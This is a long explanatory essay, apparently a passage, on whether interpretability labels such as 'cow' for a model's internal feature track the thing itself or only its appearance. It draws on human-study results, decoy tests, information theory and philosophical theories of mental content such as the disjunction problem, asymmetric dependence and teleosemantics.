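# Testing whether a model's internal feature tracks a thing in the world or only its appearance

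## How features get their labels, and what the labels leave open

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by running it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are its activations. Engineers specify how the network learns, but training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance how any particular activation will relate to the outside world. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. Much of their work involves finding a component that responds to some inputs and not to others, and giving it a name such as "cow" or "face".

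A label like "cow" is based on the inputs that activate the feature. A photograph of a cow shows both the animal and its appearance, so a feature that responded only to the appearance would get the same label. Testing the label means finding out whether the feature tracks the animal or only its appearance.

### Neurons, directions and probes

The simplest component is a neuron, a single number in one layer. Early researchers studying image classifiers hoped to find neurons that are high when a particular concept is present and near zero otherwise. Some neurons do this, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A popular explanation is that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, treats this explanation as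 a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

Researchers therefore often work with directions instead. If a layer has *d* neurons, its activations for an input *x* form a vector *h(x)* in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector *φ* in that space, and the inner product *φ · h(x)* measures how strongly the input activates that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which *φ* points along one axis.

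One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. A researcher who wants a cow probe collects the activations for a few thousand photographs, marks which photographs show a cow, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h(x) + b* is high for those. If the probe does well on photographs it was not trained on, the activations contain information that predicts whether a photograph shows a cow. Barez and colleagues stress that the network may not use this information, and that the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. Their example is a part-of-speech probe that succeeds because word frequency correlates with part of speech. For a cow probe, the most obvious correlate is the way cows look.

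A sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to choose the property first. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, so that

*h ≈ Dz*,

where the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries and most of the numbers in *z* are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h − Dz*‖² plus a penalty λ‖*z*‖₁ that discourages the use of many entries at once. Other versions keep the *k* largest entries and set the rest to zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons, and each entry is a unit that someone can try to name.

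These units tend to be cleaner than neurons, but they have their own faults. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point. A general unit can also fail to fire when a more specific one fires in its place. For example, a unit for "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" because the dictionary has a separate unit for that word. In the same way, a "cow" unit could fail to fire on a Holstein because the dictionary also has a Holstein unit. That failure would result from how the dictionary divides up concepts, and would not show whether the unit tracks cows or their look.

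### Two senses of "feature"

The word "feature" makes the question harder to see because, as Williams (2024) points out in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, researchers use it in two senses. An influential 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues describes layers that contain features such as floppy ear detectors, which are inside the model. The same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the dog, or at least to the picture. By contrast, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses "feature" for properties such as the colour red, and occasionally for directions in activation space.

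Williams borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. The vehicle is the internal activity that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing or the strength of a direction. The content is what that activity represents. On a map, the vehicle is ink and the content is terrain. It is clearer to use "feature" for the component inside the model and to treat the label "cow" as a proposal about its content.

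Distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content separates the question of which parts of the network do the representing from the question of what they represent. Williams puts the second question in a form very close to the problem here, asking whether a vision model is representing dogs or "just representing fluffy looking things". In a later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats and not cat-shaped things, which is the question that philosophical theories of content try to answer. Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for finding vehicles, and they don't by themselves determine what those vehicles represent.

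The field's working definition of a feature doesn't distinguish between tracking a thing and tracking its appearance. Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it in the model's behaviour. A direction that tracks only the look of cows predicts cows very well in ordinary photographs, and artificially increasing its activation would presumably make the model more likely to answer "cow". It therefore meets both conditions for the concept *cow* and equally for the concept *cow-looking thing*.

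### How a unit gets its name

To name a unit in a sparse autoencoder trained on an image model, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the model, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and keep the few with the strongest responses. If these show black-and-white cattle in a meadow, a brown calf at a gate, and a cow's head over a fence, she labels the unit "cow". She then checks whether the unit responds as expected to photographs she didn't use to choose the label.

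Language models can take over both steps. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure for text, which goes back to 2023 work by Steven Bills and colleagues. One model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and proposes an explanation. A second model, given only the explanation, predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each piece of new text. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and if it is low, the unit gets another attempt. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) mentions two further methods for vision models. One compares the places where a unit fires with outlines of labelled objects and textures. The other uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to pick the best-matching name from a large vocabulary.

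Checking a label on new inputs is useful because it can expose some bad labels. If a unit labelled "farm animal on grass" doesn't respond to horses in a meadow, the label is wrong. But the check can barely distinguish a unit that tracks cows from one that tracks anything that looks like a cow. Suppose 200 of 10,000 new photographs show a cow and two others show a life-size fibreglass cow. We would predict 200 responses if the unit tracks cows and 202 if it tracks their appearance. The correlation between these two sets of predictions is about 0.995, and no real unit follows any verbal explanation closely enough for a difference that small to show up in its score. A larger collection with the same mix of pictures would have the same correlation, so telling the two labels apart requires deliberately changing the mix.

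The list of top photographs also can't show whether the feature tracks cows or only their appearance, for the same reason. Photographs of real cows are much more common than photographs of fibreglass ones, so real cows would fill the list either way.

### What people recognise when they recognise a unit

The naming step also depends on the person or model doing the naming, and Colin and colleagues measured how well people do it. They studied six vision transformers, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and processes the patches together. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised models, which learn from images with class labels. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, whose broad pretraining makes them a starting point for many tasks.

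For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about 1.28 million photographs. They then took 559 images, each from a different broad class, and kept the three units that mattered most in classifying each image. Some units were chosen for more than one image, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct units per model, and about 6,000 in all. The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

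Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a unit, heatmaps of where it fires on each photograph, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. In the *localizability* task, they clicked where they expected the unit to fire on a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the spot with the highest activation scores 100. In the *semanticity* task, they described the unit in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the nine photographs, which averages 0.19 for mismatched pairs. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

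| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B, the supervised model of their own size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Performance on standard vision tasks does not predict how the models rank. Models whose units concentrate their activity in a small part of the image tend to rank higher on localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although a correlation across only six models is weak evidence. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement, so confidence can be misleading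 when people name units by eye.

Even a high score leaves open whether a unit represents cows or only the look of cows. ViT-B's score of 86 means that people who have studied nine pictures can pick up a regularity and find it again in a tenth. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, defines interpretability in this way, as people recognising a common visual pattern in a unit's top images and generalising it to new ones. Suppose a participant has seen nine cows and is then shown a photograph of a fibreglass cow outside a steakhouse. She clicks on the fibreglass cow. If the unit fires there, she gets full marks, whether the unit represents the cow look or represents cows and has fired by mistake.

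Written descriptions have the same limitation, because CLIP scores them by comparing a word such as "cow" with a crop of pixels. Both the scorer and the unit receive only an image of the animal. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external model cannot supply a direct ground truth for whether a description captures a unit. They add that a model with more interpretable features may still fail under distribution shift, when its inputs differ in kind from earlier ones.

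Colin and colleagues have also made the experimental procedure stricter. Earlier studies showed participants a unit's top images, with a set of low-activation images for contrast, and asked which of two new images matched the top ones. When the researchers replaced the top images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit, people still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for one model and 53.6% for another, where guessing gives 50%. They could succeed by using the low-activation images to work out what the unit did not respond to.

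The 2024 experiments dealt with a related shortcut. If all the top images show fish and all the contrast images show dogs, a participant can sort by category without noticing any pattern. Colin and colleagues therefore drew the contrast images from the same categories as the top images, or from neighbouring ones. Under this control, participants were right in 85.1% of trials for dictionary units (from a relative of the sparse autoencoder) and 76.2% for single neurons in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. This is good evidence that dictionaries yield more recognisable units. But the control makes category less useful as a clue, so participants have to go by the visual pattern, and a high score is, if anything, a purer measure of appearance.

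### From the animal to the activation

When a "cow" unit responds to a photograph of a cow, its activation results from a chain of causes. Light reflects off the cow into a camera, the sensor converts the light into pixel values, and the network's layers convert the pixel values into activations, including that of the unit. In ordinary photographs, each stage is a reliable sign of the others. The unit's response therefore carries information about the cow, the reflected light and the pixels, and it could represent any of the three.

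Grass accompanies cows, but a cow does not affect the unit through the grass, so a researcher can remove the grass by photographing cows on a beach. She cannot remove a cow's appearance in the same way, because the unit has access to a cow only through the light the cow reflects.

The candidates fall into two groups. On the *worldly* hypothesis, the unit's content concerns the thing itself, as in "there is a cow". Philosophers call such content distal. If the unit responds to a fibreglass cow, it misrepresents it as a real one. On the *surface* hypothesis, the content concerns the input or the appearance, as in "cow-shaped brown patch", and the same response is accurate. Philosophers call this content proximal when it concerns the stimulus at the sensor. Both hypotheses fit the top photographs, the check on new photographs and a localizability score of 86. Saying that the unit represents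 whatever triggers it would not resolve this, because the unit could then never be wrong, which is known as the disjunction problem.

The choice between "cow" and "cow look" as a label makes little difference as long as the photographs resemble those that produced the label. It starts to matter when someone relies on the label in conditions where cows look different, such as in thermal images of a herd at night. A unit that tracks only the look may then miss real cows and respond to other things that have that look. The system may give no sign of these errors, and Barez and colleagues count such silent failures among the risks of building safety monitors on sparse-autoencoder features.

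## What a response to a decoy does and does not show

The obvious way to test whether a "cow" unit tracks cows or only their look is to show it a decoy, such as a cow-shaped mug. As with the fibreglass cow, a response would be a mistake if the unit tracks cows but accurate if it tracks their look. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the same choice in the case of thoughts. Their standard example, from Jerry Fodor, is a person who looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. We would ordinarily say that she had a false thought about a horse, but it is hard to explain why the thought was about a horse when a cow caused it.

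In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, John and Steve apply this case to neural networks. They also imagine a neuron that fires at pictures of the actress Halle Berry and then at a picture of someone impersonating her. Here too we want to say that the neuron represents Halle Berry and misrepresents the impersonator as her.

### The disjunction problem

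Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, shows why the simplest theory of content can't deliver that verdict. The theory is that an internal state represents a property if things with that property reliably cause the state. The problem then follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that a state *S* means "horse".
2. In bad light, a cow that looks like a horse can cause *S*. The person then believes, falsely, that there is a horse outside.
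3. According to the theory, *S* represents whatever reliably causes it, which includes horses and also cows at night.
4. So *S* means "horse or cow at night", which contradicts the first step.
5. The animal outside is indeed a horse or a cow at night, so *S* is accurate and the person has made no mistake.

The argument about horses applies to any internal state. Applying a state falsely means applying it to something it isn't true of, but the theory makes the state true of everything that reliably causes it, so error becomes impossible. Fodor (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says that a theory of "dog" has to exclude causes such as stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs, and that philosophers have not agreed on how to exclude them.

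Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they label a unit by what it correlates with. They would label the impersonator neuron "Halle Berry or impersonator", and no picture of an impersonator could count against that label. John adds that a unit that really represented horses would sometimes fire at cows at night, so it would look polysemantic, and a researcher searching for a unit that responds only to horses might pass it over.

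*Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) objects that correlation leaves plenty of room for error. If a state means "cow" whenever it is positively correlated with cows, it can still occur without a cow. The paper is right that ruling out error requires the stronger premise that every reliable cause of a state counts toward its meaning. But positive correlation alone doesn't determine which label is correct. A unit that fires at cows and cow-shaped mugs is positively correlated with cows, with cows-or-mugs and with a cow-like appearance, so choosing among these labels requires a further criterion.

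### Changing the mix of photographs

How good a label appears depends heavily on the photographs used to test it. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 100 cows, one cow-shaped mug and 899 pictures of other things. A unit that fires at anything that looks like a cow fires on 101 of them. Scored as a cow detector, it is wrong only about the mug, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

In a second collection, of 100 cows and 100 cow-shaped mugs, the same unit fires at all 200 objects, so its accuracy drops to 50% although the unit hasn't changed. The correlation between firing and cows, which was 0.994 in the first collection, disappears because the unit's firing no longer varies. Reporting the firing rates for cows and mugs separately is more informative. Both rates are 100% here, and neither depends on the mix of cows and mugs.

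However, the researcher can't tell from the second collection what the unit represents. The unit scores 50% there for the label "cow", but it scores 100% in both collections for the label "cow-looking thing". The researcher has learned only that the unit doesn't distinguish cows from these mugs.

### Four readings of the same response

There are at least four ways to read the response to the mug. The unit may represent cows and respond to the mug by mistake. It may represent "cow or cow-shaped mug". It may represent the look that cows and such mugs share. Or the researcher's tool may have isolated the wrong unit, in which case the response is weak evidence of what the model represents.

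In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober distinguish the labels "cow or mug" and "cow look". A mug is another object that could have been in front of the camera, whereas the look is a later stage in the causal chain that starts with the cow. Roche and Sober call the difficulty of ruling out the later stage the distality problem, and they show that it is hard to rule out both rival labels with probabilities alone.

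Firing rates alone, however carefully measured, are unlikely to settle a unit's label. One simple rule labels the unit with the content that is most probable when it fires. "Cow or mug" is true whenever "cow" is true and sometimes when it isn't, so it always beats "cow". Another rule picks the content that makes firing most probable. If the unit fires at 95% of cows and 40% of mugs, because some cows are half hidden and most mugs are crude, the rate for "cow or mug" must lie between those figures, so "cow" wins. But if a cow affects the unit only through its look, the unit must fire at the look at least 95% of the time, so "cow" can't beat "cow look". Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories of this purely probabilistic kind and 240 hybrids. Some could exclude the disjunction and some could exclude the stages before and after the object, but none could do both.

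The best evidence that the unit represents cows and is wrong about the mug would be that the rest of the system treats the mug as a cow. A reader who commented on John and Steve's dialogue proposes a test of this kind. Suppose someone's "horse" neuron fires at a cow in the dark, and we ask her what she expects to see when she shines a torch on it. If she confidently expects a horse, she was wrong, but if she thinks brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely, the neuron may just mean "horse or cow at night". A similar test for the mug would check whether the unit's activity leads the model to predict that the object is heavy, eats grass or will look like a cow from behind.

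A recording from a human brain comes close to this case. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. At one site in one patient, activity rose for pictures of the Sydney Opera House, pictures of the Baha'i Temple and the words "Sydney Opera", but not for the words "Eiffel Tower". The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one landmark. The recording alone would fit the labels "Opera House or Baha'i Temple" and "Opera House, in error" equally well, but the patient's own report makes the second the better reading.

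A "cow" unit could also fire at the mug without the model having made an error. Boghossian points out that thinking platypuses aren't mammals may cause someone to think that cows are, and this second thought is about cows although no cow caused it. Similarly, a cow-shaped mug could activate a model's "cow" unit because it depicts a cow, even while the model correctly classifies it as a mug. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a neuron, famous for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston, that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The patient probably hadn't confused the two. A researcher therefore needs some evidence that the model has mistaken the decoy for the real thing before calling a response an error.

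The label "cow or mug" gains support if the unit fires just as strongly when the mug's handle is in full view, the model answers "mug", and other units distinguish cows from mugs. The unit then seems to mark a broader category that the model divides further. The category needn't be as odd as the label sounds. A model that has to caption toys, drawings and farm scenes may benefit from a unit that covers both cows and depictions of cows.

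To support the claim that a unit represents a cow's appearance, the researcher also needs pictures of cows whose usual appearance is hidden. Such a unit should not activate for a cow wrapped in a blanket, even if an ear tag and a milking machine make it obvious what the animal is. It should also activate for the mug, whatever else the picture shows.

By this standard, the actual Halle Berry neuron was probably not tracking appearance. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that it responded to photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and the written words "Halle Berry", which have no visual features in common. It also responded to several pictures of her in costume as the masked Catwoman, but not to images of other Catwomen. According to Scientific American, the neuron fired at the masked figure if the patient knew it was Berry. Another Catwoman is a weaker decoy than the imagined impersonator,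 because she shares Berry's costume but not necessarily her face. The paper reports the lack of response to other Catwomen without showing the data, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that held the picture constant. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2014), in *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, blended the faces of two people a patient knew. Just before each blend, they showed one of the original faces, which tends to make people see the other face in the blend. One neuron responded to Whoopi Goldberg and not to Bob Marley. For the same set of blends, it fired 7.84 times a second when the patient reported seeing Goldberg and 2.40 times when he reported seeing Marley. A unit that represented only the picture's appearance would have fired at about the same rate in both cases. A simple classifier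 could predict his answer from this neuron's firing in 77% of trials. Across all the recordings, only 23 of 75 responses individually predicted the patient's answer better than chance, but on average firing clearly followed what the patients reported.

Many selective neurons lack this kind of support, however. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The other 228 may have been responding to how the picture looked.

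The last possible explanation is that the researcher's tool has isolated the wrong unit. The Opera House recording has this weakness because it came from a multi-unit, a group of nearby neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. One neuron might have responded to the Opera House and another to the Baha'i Temple. Tools for neural networks can also mix or split units, for instance when a sparse autoencoder assigns some cows to a more specific unit. Chance correlations can also mislead her. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with the size of the model. If she searches a very large model for something that correlates with cows, she may therefore find a unit that has little to do with them. She has reason to suspect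 her tool if the response to the mug disappears when she retrains the dictionary, or if another method finds a component in the same layer that responds to cows but not to mugs.

### The perfect decoy

Suppose a photograph of a cow-shaped mug is identical, pixel for pixel, to a photograph of a real cow. A vision model's activations are a function of its input, so every neuron, direction, dictionary unit and probe takes the same value for both photographs. The "cow" unit therefore fires for both or for neither, whatever it represents.

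The blended faces are not a counterexample, even though the same picture produced different firing on different occasions. The face shown just before had altered how the patient saw the blend, and a brain is never in quite the same state twice. For a system with a memory, the input must include everything the system can draw on, such as earlier pictures or the preceding conversation. Even if all of that is the same, a brain or a model that behaves partly at random may respond differently, but the difference will not depend on whether a cow was there.

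Information theory turns this into a general limit, the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be whether a cow is present, *X* the input and *Z* the unit's activation. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *Z*) measures, in bits, how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the cow on average. If the cow can affect the activation only through the input, then

*I*(*W*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*).

The proof takes two lines. The information that *X* and *Z* jointly carry about *W* can be added up in either order:

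*I*(*W*; *X*) + *I*(*W*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*W*; *Z*) + *I*(*W*; *X* | *Z*).

The second term on the left is zero because, given the input, the activation adds no information about the cow. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*W*; *Z*) can't exceed *I*(*W*; *X*). Roche and Sober use the same condition when they assume that a later stage of the causal chain "screens off" the earlier ones from the belief.

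In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, determining whether a photograph shows a cow takes 0.469 bits of information on average, and the unit's response provides 0.461 of them. In the collection of 100 cows and 100 mugs, it takes one bit, and the response provides none. If handles and glaze are visible in the photographs, the input contains the missing bit but the unit's response doesn't reflect it. If the mugs are perfect decoys, the input doesn't contain that bit, so no unit in any model could provide it.

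A person looking at the same photographs couldn't tell a perfect decoy from a cow either, and could only go by how common cows and mugs are. In the first collection, a photograph with the cow look shows a cow 100 times out of 101, so even the best possible cow detector would fire at the mug. Firing at a perfect decoy therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis that the unit represents cows.

An informative test uses decoys that the available evidence could expose. The mug's handle might be visible, or a teaspoon beside it might show that the "cow" is ten centimetres tall. That evidence also has to reach the model. If the software shrinks each photograph before the first layer and the handle vanishes, the model may have no way to detect the decoy. The researcher can check by training a separate classifier on the shrunken photographs. If it can tell new cows from new mugs, the evidence must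 be in the input. If a probe on the activations of the unit's own layer also succeeds, the evidence reached that layer. If the classifier fails, the evidence may still be there, because a better classifier might find it. Adding a second camera or a depth sensor would raise the limit on what the model could distinguish, because its input would contain more evidence.

Even with good decoys, neither result is conclusive. If the unit fires at a cow-shaped mug with a visible handle, that favours the view that it tracks the cow look, or "cow or mug", although a poor cow detector would also fire. If the unit doesn't fire, it isn't tracking the crude cow look, but it could be tracking a finer one, such as "cow-looking and without a handle". The researcher can make this less plausible by revealing the decoy in other ways, such as through its size, material, surroundings or a caption. If the response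 falls each time, any look that fits all the results needs a long and arbitrary description, while "cow" explains them all.

### Was "looks like a cow" the right label all along?

A sceptic might say that there is no puzzle here. The model receives only pixels, and the unit fires when they form a certain pattern. "Looks like a cow" describes this without implying that the unit makes mistakes. Boghossian describes a similar worry about thoughts. A cow can cause a "cow" thought only by stimulating the senses, and the same stimulation would presumably cause the thought if no cow were there. The thought would then seem to be about the stimulation.

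This argument would rule out too much if it held in general, because people also see cows only through patterns of light on the retina. If that were enough to make the content of a state a matter of appearances, nobody would ever think about a cow. Roche and Sober treat this consequence as a reason to reject a theory of content. They accept that some beliefs are about retinal states, but hold that others are about the outside world. The fact that a vision model has learned only from photographs doesn't help the sceptic either. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, relays Barry Loewer's example of a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. The word still seems to mean aardvarks, not pictures of aardvarks.

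Fodor's reply, as Boghossian reports it, is that there is no fixed list of appearances for the thought to be about. Someone with the right background knowledge can recognise a cow from a glimpse or a whiff, and almost any stimulation could prompt somebody to recognise one. Boghossian doubts that the reply succeeds, though he accepts it for the sake of argument. The reply suggests that we can tell units apart by how varied the appearances they respond to are. The Halle Berry neuron responded to a face, a masked figure and a written name, which share no single look. A unit in an image classifier may respond only to brown patches with four legs. The list of appearances for that unit is short, so the sceptic's label is probably the better one.

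The sceptic's case is also stronger for a classifier that only outputs a name. Such a model doesn't predict what a torch would reveal, so the commenter's test can't be applied to it. Steve concedes that when a simple classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we call this a mistake because our standard is that it should pick out real cats. It is less clear that the classifier is wrong by any standard of its own.

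But the surface label also faces the disjunction problem. "Cow-shaped brown patch" is also a claim about content, and a patch of noise that looks like nothing to a person might trigger the unit. If it does, either the unit has misrepresented the noise as a cow-shaped patch, or its content was "cow-shaped patch or noise of this kind" all along. The sceptic can avoid the choice by saying that the unit represents whatever pixel patterns trigger it, but then the label can never be wrong and gives us no information about new inputs. Any label that can be wrong, whether "cow" or "cow look", needs a standard of correctness beyond a list of triggers. Function-based theories try to base that standard on what the unit is for, although Altschul (2015) argues that they face the disjunction problem too.

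## Deciding what would make the label true

Suppose engineers train an image classifier on farm photographs, none of which shows a toy, a statue or a mug, and one unit comes to fire at cows. After training, somebody shows the model a cow-shaped mug, and the unit fires. Whether this is an error depends on what the unit represents. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding that, and the rules give different answers for decoys such as the mug.

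The rules apply only if the unit's firing amounts to a claim that a cow is present. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the system's attitudes to whole propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a "cow" unit can be active in a model that correctly answers "mug", so we assume that this model answers "cow".

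The candidate contents can differ in two ways, which Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls horizontal and vertical. Horizontal candidates are different stages of the causal chain from the cow to the unit. Vertical candidates are different properties of the same object, such as being a cow, a mammal or a brown thing with a certain outline. A mug, like a cow, is an object in front of the camera, so showing the unit a mug mainly tests the vertical candidates.

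### Information and correlation

Fred Dretske's theory of 1981 starts from information. A state *R* carries the information that *C* is the case if, given certain background conditions,

*P*(*C* | *R*) = 1,

and the background conditions alone leave *C* uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell. If the bells in a neighbourhood ring only when a person presses them, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, it no longer does.

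In the farm photographs the unit fires only at cows, so its firing carries the information that there is a cow. Once the images include mugs that also make it fire, its firing no longer carries that information. A state can't carry false information in this sense, so firing at a mug can't count as an error.

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" even more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a common usage in which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. They point out that this usage gives no way to identify misrepresentation. For example, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on her right, although her visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

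Dretske first tried to allow for error by proposing that a representation's content is fixed during a learning period. This resembles the division between training and deployment. On this view, a unit that learned on cows means "cow", so its later response to a mug is a mistake. But the unit might well have fired at a mug if someone had included one in the training photographs, so its content would depend on whether anyone happened to do so. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, report wide agreement that the proposal fails, partly because the original difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period.

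Newer informational theories drop the demand for certainty. In the version by Usher that Artiga and Sebastián examine, a state *R*ᵢ represents *S*ᵢ if, for every rival cause *S*ⱼ and every rival state *R*ⱼ,

*P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ᵢ) > *P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) and *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ) > *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ⱼ).

In words, *S*ᵢ triggers the state more reliably than anything else does, and the state is better evidence of *S*ᵢ than any other state is. This condition allows for some errors. If the unit fires less often at mugs than at cows, "cow" is a better label than "mug", and firing at a mug can be an error.

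However, this rule fails when a decoy is good enough. The dronefly is a harmless insect that has evolved to look like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid droneflies too. Suppose a predator's "bee" state occurs for 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it meets, and droneflies make up 60% of these insects. Bees then account for only 40% of the state's occurrences, and the first inequality fails because bees trigger the state no more reliably than droneflies do. If bees evolved to look less typical, the comparison would favour "dronefly". But a predator has no reason to avoid harmless food, so its behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "danger".

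Artiga and Sebastián conclude that correlation is the wrong basis for content, since killing some bees shouldn't change what a predator's state means. Likewise, moving the classifier from a farm to a gift shop, where nearly everything that triggers the cow unit is a mug, shouldn't by itself change what the unit represents.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), relies on how causal connections depend on one another instead of on frequencies. A state means "cow" if cows cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because cows do. The dependence must run one way, so mugs would not cause the state if cows didn't, but cows would still cause it if mugs didn't.

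This seems to give the intuitive answer. The mug activates the unit only because it looks like the cows the unit was formed on. If we retrained the model to ignore mugs, the unit would still fire at cows, but retraining it to ignore cows would probably stop the unit firing at mugs too. So the unit means "cow", and its response to the mug is a mistake, however many mugs there are.

However, the answer depends on how we break the connection between cows and the unit. Suppose we leave the model alone and change the cows, by breeding a herd that looks like nothing in the photographs. Cows no longer trigger the unit, but the mug still does, so the mug's connection to the unit didn't depend on the cows' connection. Both depend on the connection between the cow look and the unit, which suggests that the unit means "cow look". Fodor's point that a real concept has no fixed list of looks doesn't help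 much with a unit in a simple classifier.

The theory also seems to rely on the notion of function, as well as on causal connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor refers to an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose perceptual systems work as they should.

### What the frog's eye is for

Function-based theories, called teleosemantics, usually explain a part's function by its history. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function, and a stopped heart still has that function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but making it isn't their function because the noise didn't help animals survive. If a state can have the function of representing something, misrepresentation can be a kind of malfunction.

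Dretske adopted this idea in the 1980s, arguing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his account, it has that function because some process recruited it to indicate that thing and to cause a movement. If training recruited our unit to indicate cows, its firing at the mug is a mistake. But Dretske's notion of indication still requires certainty, and Fodor doubted that a state being recruited would ever meet that standard. Our unit wouldn't have met it early in training, when it fired at all sorts of things.

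Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories that avoid this requirement. A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past its eyes. Millikan and Neander disagree about whether the state that triggers the snap represents food, in which case the frog is wrong about the pellet, or only a small dark moving thing, in which case it is right.

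Fodor argued that evolution couldn't settle whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. If the two always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. But this doesn't help with the frog. Both properties were causes, since frogs got flies to eat by detecting small dark moving things.

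Neander's example of an antelope gene shows how general the difficulty is. The gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, which increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope climb to richer pasture, which improves its health. Selection favoured the gene for the whole sequence, so we need a further reason to single out one stage as its function.

Millikan looks at the *consumers* of a representation, the systems that use it. On her account, a state represents whatever had to be true in the past for a consumer to do its job by using that state. The frog's digestive system is a consumer, and it did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped. So the state represents frog food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

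The state only has to have matched food often enough to be useful, so it can be an unreliable sign of food. Suppose a system loses 20 points for missing a cow and one point for a false alarm. Its best policy is to fire whenever the probability of a cow exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so most of its alarms could be false. A reader of John and Steve's dialogue suggests training toy models with incentives of this kind, so researchers would know in advance which component is an imperfect detector of what.

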